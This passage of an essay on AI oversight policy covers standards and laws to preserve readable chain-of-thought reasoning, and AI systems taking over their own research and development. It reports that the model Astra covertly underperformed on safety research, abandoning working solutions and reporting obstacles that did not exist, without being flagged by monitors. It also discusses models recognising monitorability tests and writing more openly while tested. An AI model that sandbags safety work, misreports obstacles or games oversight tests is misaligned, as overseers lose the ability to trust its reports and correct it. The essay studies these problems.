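After the leak about Astra, Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to get the industry to adopt a common standard for monitorability. He said this would take careful technical specifications as well as political will. Korbak, who was still at OpenAI, wanted the leading companies to commit to never training an unmonitorable model at full scale.

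Kokotajlo is right about the specifications. A limit on depth would be easy to check, but Astra would probably have passed it even though its reasoning became harder to monitor. A minimum score on a monitorability test addresses that problem directly, but a model might recognise the test and write more openly than usual. A good standard would probably need both requirements, and a rule against training the reasoning to look harmless.

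Mowshowitz doubts that voluntary limits would last. If more depth makes models better, he argues, every company will be tempted to add a little more than its rivals. He would prefer a law, though not one that protects readability whatever the drawbacks. He would accept a ban on a particular technique if that technique would otherwise set off a race. Because governments are slow, he wants companies to make public commitments in the meantime, worded so that they don't legally count as an agreement.

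Pachocki also calls for "widely mandated safety bars" that a company would have to meet before developing a model further, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. OpenAI has said it will work with other developers on standards, with or without government support.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks it is a mistake to build rules on readable reasoning. He considers the effort to protect it worthwhile, but argues that readable reasoning was always too fragile to be the backstop for long-term safety, and that strategies that depend on it will eventually fail. Getting everyone to coordinate around something so fragile is, he thinks, about as bad a strategy as he can imagine. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that people shouldn't break a useful tool early just because it will break one day, especially when they have nothing to replace it. He added that researchers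 can measure how much to rely on it.

Achiam is probably right about the long run, because models keep getting better at reasoning without writing. But this mainly counts against a permanent rule. A temporary rule could end when another method did as well on the same tests, much as the Forum suggested for architectures. It would also have to come with regular testing. Otherwise, companies might keep relying on readable reasoning after it had stopped revealing much, which seems to be Achiam's main worry.

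Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, agrees with Achiam but says people must preserve monitorability itself, by whatever method. He predicts that within a year, reading a model's internals will work at least as well as reading its chain of thought. Ryan Greenblatt doubts this and notes that the prediction could come true simply because the chain of thought had become worthless.

A law could follow roon's principle and require developers to show that they can detect certain kinds of misbehaviour, leaving the method to them. This is more sensible than a law requiring English, since it wouldn't need rewriting each time the technology changed. For now, the two laws would have much the same effect, because translations of activations still contain many mistakes. Mowshowitz adds that ordinary words have a practical advantage, since people outside the field can read them. A minister or a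 judge who sees a model's notes about how to avoid detection will understand the problem, but may not be persuaded by a chart of its activations.

### When machines design their successors

All these proposals depend on people choosing how the next system will work. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it may be off, but a rise to even half that share would be very fast. Pachocki expects AI systems to "increasingly drive their own development" over the next few years. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for self-improvement.

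AI systems could end up deciding whether their successors stay readable without anyone choosing to give them that decision. Suppose an AI system tries out thousands of small changes to its successor, and people approve those that make it cheaper or more capable. If 100 of the approved changes each lower a monitorability score by 1%, the score falls to 37% of its original value (0.99¹⁰⁰), even though no single change would have looked worth rejecting. Developers can prevent this by measuring monitorability after every change and capping the total loss, but someone has to set the cap before the work begins.

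The system might also put less effort into the work that keeps its successor readable. Mowshowitz describes a worrying case in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's researchers noticed that when Astra helped with safety research, it gave up on solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks. Astra met about 10% of the hidden requirements when they presented the task as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as capabilities work.

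In most of the original sessions, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. Marcus Williams of OpenAI sees no evidence of a strategy. He thinks Astra may treat such tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing them openly. That would be less sinister than deliberate sabotage, but if systems like Astra did most of the research, their successors' capabilities would still grow faster than people's ability to monitor them.

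Human supervision helps only as far as the supervisors can understand what they are approving. If Claude proposes a new architecture and explains it in a ten-page report, the supervisors depend on that report and on what they can learn from Claude's reasoning. So if one generation of systems becomes less readable, supervisors will find it harder to notice when the next one does too.

The advocacy group ARI (2026) proposes that leading developers file confidential quarterly reports with the US government on how far they have automated AI research and how well people oversee it, and that they report important changes within four business days. Officials would learn how much of the work AI systems were leading, but not whether the resulting models were readable, unless the reports also included monitorability scores.

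In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to place heavy weight on keeping its own work, and any models it helps build, legible to people. If Claude really shares this priority, it may reject an unreadable design that a hurried supervisor would have approved. But the supervisor may have to rely on Claude's own description of the design to find out if Claude doesn't share it.
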